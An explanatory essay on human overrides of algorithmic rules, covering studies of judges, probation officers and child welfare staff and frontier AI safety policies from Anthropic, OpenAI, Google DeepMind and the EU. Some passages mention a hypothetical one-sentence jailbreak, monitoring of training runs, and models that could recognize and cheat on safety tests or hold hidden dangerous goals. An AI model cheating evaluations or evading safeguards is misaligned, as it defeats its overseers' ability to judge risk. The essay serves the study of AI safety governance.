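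A manager might have had good reasons for an exception, such as an unusually weak set of green applicants that month. The researchers could partly check this, because managers sometimes later hired greens they had passed over. Those greens stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired before them. But the data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that the best number of exceptions is zero.

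### Bail judges

In one large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges receive a report that scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases. They overruled 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

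Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, because a judge who wants to jail fewer people than the algorithm's designers did isn't necessarily worse at predicting who will cause trouble. Cases reached the judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

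Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by flipping a coin. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they placed more importance on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges placed more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone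 on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

The researchers could estimate what share of judges were good at overruling the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify which ones. That makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule it. The average judge had about 610 cases and 110 overrides, far more than any AI delegate will have.

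### Probation officers

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to score people on 15 items, such as criminal history and drug problems. The total score places each person at one of four risk levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) followed 259,571 people for two years. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised it.

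Among the people whose level changed, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Much of this loss came from a policy that let officers raise the risk level of sex offenders as a category. About 93% of those they moved went to the highest level, which left almost no distinction between them, and the area under the curve for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The policy was closer to a crude expert-written rule than to individual judgment, and it was a poor rule, since 13.6% of the group were rearrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. When officers acted on their own discretion, the area fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

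Closer supervision may have prevented some offenses, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer the objection, because both figures count the same 27,480 people. They also cite better evidence from an earlier study, in which people whose levels officers had changed reoffended about as often as people who started at the same level and stayed there. Supervision could explain this only if it happened to cancel out whatever extra risk the officers had seen.

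The officers' written reasons suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the officers were counting the same facts twice. More than half of the reasons cited things that the PCRA already measures, most often drug problems.

Studies of the Level of Service tools, a family of risk assessments widely used in Canada, mostly agree. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides made the adult version, the LS/CMI, less accurate, especially for sex offenders. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) studied Ontario's version, and *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) studied the version for young people. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, so he had a stake in its accuracy.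 The table also includes studies by Guay and Parent and by McCafferty, as described by Cohen and colleagues.

| Study | Tool | People | Levels overridden | Overrides that raised the level | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | PCRA | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Orton and colleagues | LSI-OR | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Generally worse |
| McCafferty | Ohio youth tool | 11,008 | 7% | Not given | No significant change |
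| Guay and Parent | LS/CMI | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse for those overridden |
| Parent and colleagues | YLS/CMI | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No better |

None of the five studies found an improvement, with override rates ranging from 6.5% to 32.5%. But officers sometimes override for reasons other than disagreement about the risk. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), a study of 15,744 offenders in Quebec, concluded that overrides arise when officers see a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how the person needs to be managed. Some federal officers raised a person's risk level because a condition such as electronic monitoring made the case more work. Such an override may serve the officer's purpose but make the prediction less accurate.

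### Child welfare staff

The most encouraging study was made possible by a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault made some of the records show up as zeros, so workers saw some wrong scores.

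In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited these families and opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that needed approval to drop, and 57% of those put in that category by mistake.

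The workers may never have realized that a score was wrong. They had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and wonder whether staff trained with the program would do as well. The study is evidence that people can compensate for a malfunction, a very clear kind of broken-leg case, but not that they can improve on a program that works. It is still a good reason to show a delegate the transcripts and raw results behind a safety score, as well as whether the model passed.

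### Too little trust and too much

People often reject a formula because they have seen it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. They asked people to forecast how well business students would do. Those who had seen a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person.

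The same researchers published a partial remedy in 2018. About a third of participants chose to use a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. The group that could make adjustments forecast more accurately as a result. So a little freedom to overrule a good model may be worth the errors it introduces if people would otherwise ignore the model.

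The opposite error is automation bias, which means following a computer despite evidence that it is wrong. Pilots can miss a problem because no alarm has sounded, and doctors can order an invasive test because software suggested it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in predictions about the future. A delegate has to do both kinds of work, so they could easily trust an automated test score too much and dismiss a forecast of misuse too readily.

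Deference can also be a way to avoid blame. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

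### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI in those experiments was much weaker than today's, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. But if combining them still tends to hurt when the AI is better, adding a person will make the result worse on more tasks as AI improves.

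Newer evidence from breast cancer screening looks more favorable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The software was also used to select which mammograms needed a second reader, and interim results had shown a 44% lower reading workload. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could be due to chance.

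The trial showed that AI improved the radiologists' work, but because no group relied on the software alone, it could not show whether the radiologists improved on the software's own results. An organization needs to know this before letting people overrule the software. Results also depend on how people and AI work together. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, which Angelova and colleagues cite, an AI's predictions did not make radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

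### Ways to limit overrides

An organization could ban overrides, but Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might then manipulate the scores to get the risk level they want. Most organizations instead allow overrides and try to prevent misuse. Researchers have tested very few of these safeguards.

The simplest limit on overrides is a cap. Developers of risk tools suggest that officers override no more than 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%, but nobody has worked out the best rate. The closest test is the 2018 experiment on algorithm aversion, in which limiting how far people could adjust the forecasts barely reduced their willingness to use the model. A cap on the number of overrides suits probation offices better than AI companies. With six major releases a year, a 10% cap would allow one override every 20 months, and a delegate who had used it would have to follow the rule even if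 a decisive fact that the rule doesn't consider showed it was wrong. A company could avoid this by capping only overrides that favor release.

Under the PCRA, officers had to justify every discretionary override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but the overrides still made prediction worse. There was no comparison group, so the overrides might have made it even worse without these checks. The written reasons were useful afterwards because they exposed the double counting. A supervisor who sees the officer's conclusion first is a weak check, and none of these studies tried a second reader who judged the case independently.

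Another option is to allow overrides only toward caution. Nearly all the PCRA overrides were of this kind, so they give some idea of what might happen. After the overrides, 4,153 people were at the highest risk level, and 21.7% of them, or about 900, were rearrested. If the officers had instead filled those 4,153 places with the people from the same group who had the highest original risk levels, about 1,020 would have been rearrested, based on the rates that Cohen and colleagues report. (This again ignores any effect of the supervision itself.) An organization that wants to be more cautious may therefore do better to lower its threshold for everyone than to let staff pick out individuals.

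That comparison needs a score that ranks cases reasonably well, and AI developers may not have one. Allowing overrides only toward caution still makes sense for them if a short delay does much less harm than a missed danger. But a delegate who faces no consequences for delay will probably override too often, so developers should count the needless delays as well as the dangers caught.

The last safeguard is to score overrides once the outcomes are known. Most of the studies above did this, but for research purposes. None tested whether people overrule more wisely when told how their earlier overrides turned out. They probably would, if the feedback were quick and there were enough cases.

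### An audit of 200 decisions

An AI company could try this on decisions it makes often. Suppose it uses a rule to decide which suspicious customer accounts to suspend for attempted hacking, and reviewers may overrule the rule. The company has a separate team investigate 200 recent accounts, including 30 where reviewers overruled the rule, without telling the team the rule's result or the reviewer's decision.

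| | Accounts | Rule correct | Reviewer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed the rule | 170 | 158 | 158 |
| Reviewer suspended an account the rule would have left alone | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Reviewer left alone an account the rule would have suspended | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 175 | 171 |

The reviewers corrected 13 of the rule's 25 mistakes but made 17 new ones, so accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.5%. They left the other 12 uncorrected, all among the 170 accounts where they did not override the rule. An audit of the overrides alone would miss those mistakes and any automation bias behind them.

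The result changes if missing an attacker counts as ten points of harm and suspending an innocent customer counts as one. The 20 cautious overrides caught 6 attackers and suspended 14 innocent customers, for a net gain of 46 points. The 10 lenient ones spared 7 innocent customers but let 3 attackers continue, for a net loss of 23. The reviewers' overrides therefore gained 23 points overall, but the company would do better if it let them overrule the rule only toward suspension.

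It should also check whether a stricter rule would do even better. Suppose 8 of the 20 next most suspicious accounts belonged to attackers. Suspending those 20 would have gained 80 points and lost 12, for a net gain of 68, compared with 46 for the reviewers' 20.

Thirty overrides are too few to say much about the reviewers' skill. The reviewers were right in 13 of them (43%), but their true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 61%. If they kept overriding 15% of accounts and being right 43% of the time, the company would need more than 1,400 accounts to conclude that they were doing worse than a coin toss.

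### A record for release decisions

At the same 15% rate, a delegate with six major releases a year would take more than 30 years to make 30 overrides. The company would learn more from each override if the delegate wrote down the reasoning in a form others could check. The invented record below is for a model that passed every test the policy required.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the policy prescribes | Release |
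| What the delegate decided | Hold the model back for up to three weeks |
| Fact the policy leaves out | An outside tester got past all the safeguards with one sentence |
| How others can check it | Two engineers repeated the attack from the saved transcript, and it worked nine times out of ten |
| Does the policy already count this fact? | No, because none of its tests used this kind of prompt |
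| Prediction, with a probability | 80% that at least one of five new testers, told nothing about the attack, will find something similar within a week |
| Second reader's probability, given before seeing the first | 60% |
| What would end the override | Engineers fix the weakness, and the five testers cannot get past the new safeguards in another week |
| Result, entered later by somebody else | Two of the five testers found a similar attack |

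Asking about double counting would have identified many of the probation officers' overrides. The prediction matters most, because the company will probably never find out whether releasing the model on time would have led to serious harm. But it can find out within a week whether the weakness was easy to discover, and score both readers' answers.

A delegate who overrides the rule in order to release a model should keep a stricter version of the same record. If they think an alarming test result was a fluke, they should record what was wrong with the test and what they expect a corrected test to show. The company should then run the corrected test before it releases the model.

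## Rules derived from data and thresholds written by experts

The formulas that did better than clinicians and admissions committees were mostly actuarial, fitted to the recorded outcomes of earlier cases. AI developers have no such records, so specialists wrote the capability thresholds in the developers' safety policies from their own understanding of the danger. The research on mechanical rules is still relevant to these thresholds, because in the 1970s the Oregon psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes found that a formula can beat experts even if nobody has fitted it to any outcomes.

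### Formulas without outcome data

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test scores to rate 861 psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, so the equation imitated the clinician. Most of the equations predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the equations' ratings correlated 0.31.

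The gain is small but surprising, since the equations were derived entirely from the clinicians' own judgments. The likely reason for it is that a clinician may rate the same scores differently when tired or after seeing a very disturbed patient, while the equation always applies the clinician's usual weights.

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how much such consistency is worth. It breaks a judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, into four quantities:

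*accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)*

- *Rₑ* is the predictability of the task, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcome.
- *Rₛ* is the judge's consistency, or how closely a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce the judgments.
- *G* is the matching between those two weighted sums.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the weighted cues miss.

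To derive the equation, we fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcome and another to the judgment, each with a remainder. If we scale the outcome and the judgment to a variance of 1, the sums have standard deviations of *Rₑ* and *Rₛ*, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *Rₑ*²) and √(1 − *Rₛ*²). Each remainder is uncorrelated with the cues, so the correlation between outcome and judgment has only two parts, one from the two sums and one from the two remainders.

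Suppose the task's predictability is 0.7, the matching is 0.9, the judge's consistency is 0.7, and *C* is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.44. An equation fitted to the judge has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A formula with the best possible weights would reach 0.70. Making the judge consistent therefore achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement and requires no recorded outcomes. The judge would match the equation only if *C* were about 0.37, because 0.44 + 0.37 × 0.51 is 0.63. The judge's departures from habit would then have to reflect a good deal of real knowledge, and the studies of overrides suggest that they seldom do.

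Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula doesn't have to be based on a judge's decisions. Dawes put all the facts about a case on the same scale, reversed any that counted against the outcome, and added them up with equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the outcome in three of Dawes's examples.

| What they predicted | Judges | Equations imitating the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
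|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time. They also predicted better than the fitted weights for both groups of students. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. The exact weights matter little when the facts are positively correlated. If two facts have a correlation of 0.5, a score that counts one of them double has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that counts them equally.

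### Ranking cases and setting a cutoff

An AI developer could use either method now. Its specialists could agree on eight questions about a model's abilities and safeguards, score each from one to five, and add up the scores. The same scores would then always lead to the same verdict, whoever was in charge. This would remove the noise in how people combine evidence, but they might still score the same evidence differently. The specialists would still have to choose the right questions and know which answers are bad signs, as Dawes's method requires.

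But a developer also needs to know where to put the cutoff, which these studies don't show. A university with 20 places can admit the 20 applicants with the highest scores, so it only needs a formula that ranks people well. A developer has to decide whether a single model is safe enough. That depends on the actual level of risk, which correlation doesn't measure.

Suppose specialists set a threshold of 60 points on a hacking test, and a company delays any model that reaches it. The company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the risk rises tenfold with every 20 points. If a model scoring 60 has a risk of 1 in 10,000, the threshold should be 80, and the company is delaying some models needlessly. If the risk at 60 is 1 in 100, the threshold should be 40, and the company is releasing some models with almost ten times the risk it meant to accept. The test ranks the models perfectly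 and everyone applies the rule consistently in both cases, so the company could tell only from outcomes which case it is in.

A threshold written by experts can be as consistent as the rules that outperformed expert judgment in studies, but unlike those rules, it isn't derived from data on how often harm occurs. It is only that consistent if people can apply it mechanically, and many thresholds in AI policies are worded so that two careful readers could interpret them differently.

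### How Anthropic moved from levels to arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, looked a lot like a mechanical rule because it consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher ones largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need.

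The 2023 policy also contained numbers that were easy to check. Staff had to test models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer, in effective computing power, between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that one round of tests had been three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

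The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what happened next.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that the model is far enough from a threshold replaces tests specified in advance. Testing moves from every three months to every six. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic splits its threshold for automated AI research in two, and drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. |
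| 2.2, May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy around "strong arguments" and regular Risk Reports. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the threshold for automated research. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. |
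| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated research again. |

#### Why the levels went

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite in February 2026. One was that its preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Other reasons, unrelated to accuracy, were that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

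The ambiguity seems to have done less damage to Anthropic's own decisions than to its influence on others. When the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. This was sensible, and Anthropic reports that the third level's safeguards proved affordable. But it could not persuade governments or competitors to act on a danger it was unsure about itself. The better argument against keeping the levels is that the same caution could become extremely expensive if the next safeguards required a government's help.

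#### What version 3.4 leaves to judgment

One threshold in version 3.4 concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model reaches this threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. No score determines whether the help is significant or the argument is strong. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. Its promise to delay its most capable models until it meets the standard applies only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

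The threshold for automated AI research contains more numbers. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year increases the effective computing power behind a model ninefold, a doubled year would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that the overall rate has to rise, so the threshold would not be met if AI only restored progress that would otherwise have slowed to half its normal rate.

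Anthropic has introduced or revised this threshold in at least four versions of the policy and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic told investors days later that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its judgment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count progress it merely expects, but this means that whether the threshold is met can depend on who makes the forecast.

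The final decision also depends on judgment. Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the criticisms, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis for a model released between reports only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those already covered.

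Most of the precise numbers that remain are about the process. For example, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and outside reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days. These rules make the process easier to check but don't make the verdict consistent. The chief executive and the officer also see the authors' conclusion before forming their own. Anthropic could get more independent judgments by having both read the evidence and write down a probability before they see that conclusion.

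### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies of this kind. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, was unusually mechanical in tying decisions to risk ratings. Staff had to test a model whenever its effective computing power doubled and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release the model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A critic who otherwise welcomed the framework said its thresholds were too high, a claim nobody could prove or disprove without data on outcomes.

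In 2025 OpenAI reduced the ratings to two, High and Critical, and now asks whether the safeguards at each level reduce the risk enough. For hacking, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. An assessor still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

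In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin reports that OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% more computing. The monitoring is mandatory for the company's most capable models, so it starts without people first having to agree that a particular training run is dangerous.

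OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 go further and call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by the journalist 卜, lists the main requirements. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the documentation, and any one of them can stop the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous run, all three would clear it less than 1% of the time. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so the real figure would be higher.

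At the end of November, OpenAI also suggested a new way to set thresholds, using perplexity alongside other tests (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Companies that used the same text and method could compare their models exactly. But perplexity has the same limitation as Dawes's formulas, since it can rank models without showing which are dangerous. OpenAI has not said what the threshold should be.

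Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Staff run early warning tests with alert thresholds set below those levels to leave time to respond, and these alerts are fairly mechanical. Under the original version, staff aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of the levels needs a review of its safety case before launch, which requires judgment.

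The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts some pressure on companies to be precise. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers in measurable terms, include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, allow a safety margin, and report to the EU's AI Office. But each company chooses its own tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and a California law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

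| Policy | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Testing intervals, a sixfold buffer, safeguards for the lower levels | How to test, and everything about the higher levels |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Dates for reports, who approves them, what counts as doubled progress | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether an argument is strong |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Two levels, each requiring safeguards | Whether a model has reached them, and whether the safeguards are enough |
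| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | A pause after an unanswered alert, and a veto for each senior reviewer | Whether the case for safety is convincing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Alert thresholds, and a review before launch | Whether a model has reached a critical level, and whether its safety case is sound |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, a report to the AI Office | Which tiers to use, and how much risk to accept |

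### Safety cases

Anthropic's strong arguments, OpenAI's documentation and Google DeepMind's reviews all draw on the idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system's risks are acceptable in the setting where people will use it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

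A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not cause a catastrophe". Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence, which helps a reviewer see which is weakest. No formula combines the claims into a verdict, so a safety case is a form of structured judgment rather than a mechanical rule.

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026 as documents that would quantify risk, but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed (a model having dangerous goals across all kinds of situations) is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model did have such goals, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers might both think they agree with these claims, even if one takes them to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and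 a 75% chance of preventing the harm, and the other takes them to mean 10% and 55%. The first reader would then put the chance that a model is misaligned and the harm is not prevented at 0.25%, and the second would put it at 4.5%, which is 18 times as high.

The claim that misalignment is very unlikely rests on four smaller claims, each of which supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a more confident conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose either of two findings alone would lower a reader's estimate from 50% to 20%. If the findings are independent, together they lower it to about 6%. If both come from tests that a model could recognize and cheat on in the same way, the estimate should stay at about 20%. Somebody has to judge how much the evidence overlaps, and the people who wrote the case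 have an obvious incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Contractors and defense officials had spent years preparing a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that they had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. He found that they had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

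OpenAI's guidelines include a safeguard against this. Someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply. This is probably the most useful part of the guidelines, as long as the dissenter has enough time and information and isn't penalized for causing a delay. OpenAI could also record how often a dissent changes a decision, because if none ever does, the dissents may have become paperwork as well.

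### Was it right to give up preset levels?

The best argument for the change is that a fixed test can become a poor guide while the rule based on it stays the same. For example, a developer could consistently apply an old biology test that nearly every model passes and learn almost nothing from the results. Anthropic said in 2024 that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It now also considers a fixed list of safeguards "overly rigid" for future models.

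However, the strong-argument standard gives up much of the consistency of expert-written thresholds, which was the one advantage they shared with the formulas that beat experts. Two executives can read the same report, disagree about whether its argument is strong, and both be following the policy. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It is also harder to catch a company breaking the new policy, because showing that an argument was too weak is much harder than showing that the 2023 tests were three days late, which only required checking the dates.

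Anthropic has kept some targets that are easier to check, though they don't decide whether it releases a model. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The standard is fairly clear, although Anthropic assessed its own result. It could make such a result a condition for release, for example by requiring that the internal method find no serious jailbreak in a new model within a set number of hours.

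Preset rules and arguments also suit different parts of a decision. A fixed rule works well for starting a delay, because a badly placed cutoff then wastes only some time. People can use an argument to decide whether to end the delay, when they have more evidence and a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI's automatic pause works like this, and so does a rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). Under Anthropic's rule, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

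Nobody derived the 14-day figure from data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes that legislation include speed limits of this general kind, and favors a wait of more than 60 days. Experts chose both numbers, and either might be far from ideal. But once people agree that the model advances the frontier, they can apply either number without argument, and the wait gives researchers time to find problems that no preset test covers. Anthropic plans to publish a broader framework on the pace of development by mid-January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

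### Estimating risks nobody has observed

Nuclear engineers also had to set safety standards before they had seen many accidents. In 1975, a large US government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The researchers had too little operating history to estimate this from past meltdowns, so they traced the sequences of failures that could lead to one, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the probabilities. Three years later, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

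SaferAI's step-by-step analysis of cyberattacks applies a similar approach to AI. A developer could use such an analysis to work backward from an acceptable level of harm to a threshold, but most of the inputs are still experts' opinions. Suppose a company decided not to release any model that would raise a criminal group's chance of creating and installing malware from 25% to more than 45%. One of SaferAI's two workshop groups estimated that a model able to solve the hardest puzzle would raise the chance to at least 70%, while the other estimated 38%. Whether the company released the model would therefore depend on which group it had asked.

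Such a threshold is still better than one that specialists choose without an explicit calculation, because people can find the number they disagree about and test it. For example, a trial with volunteers could show whether the model raises their success rate by 10 percentage points or 45, and the company could then move the threshold. This would replace one opinion in the calculation with data, even though nobody had observed a catastrophe.

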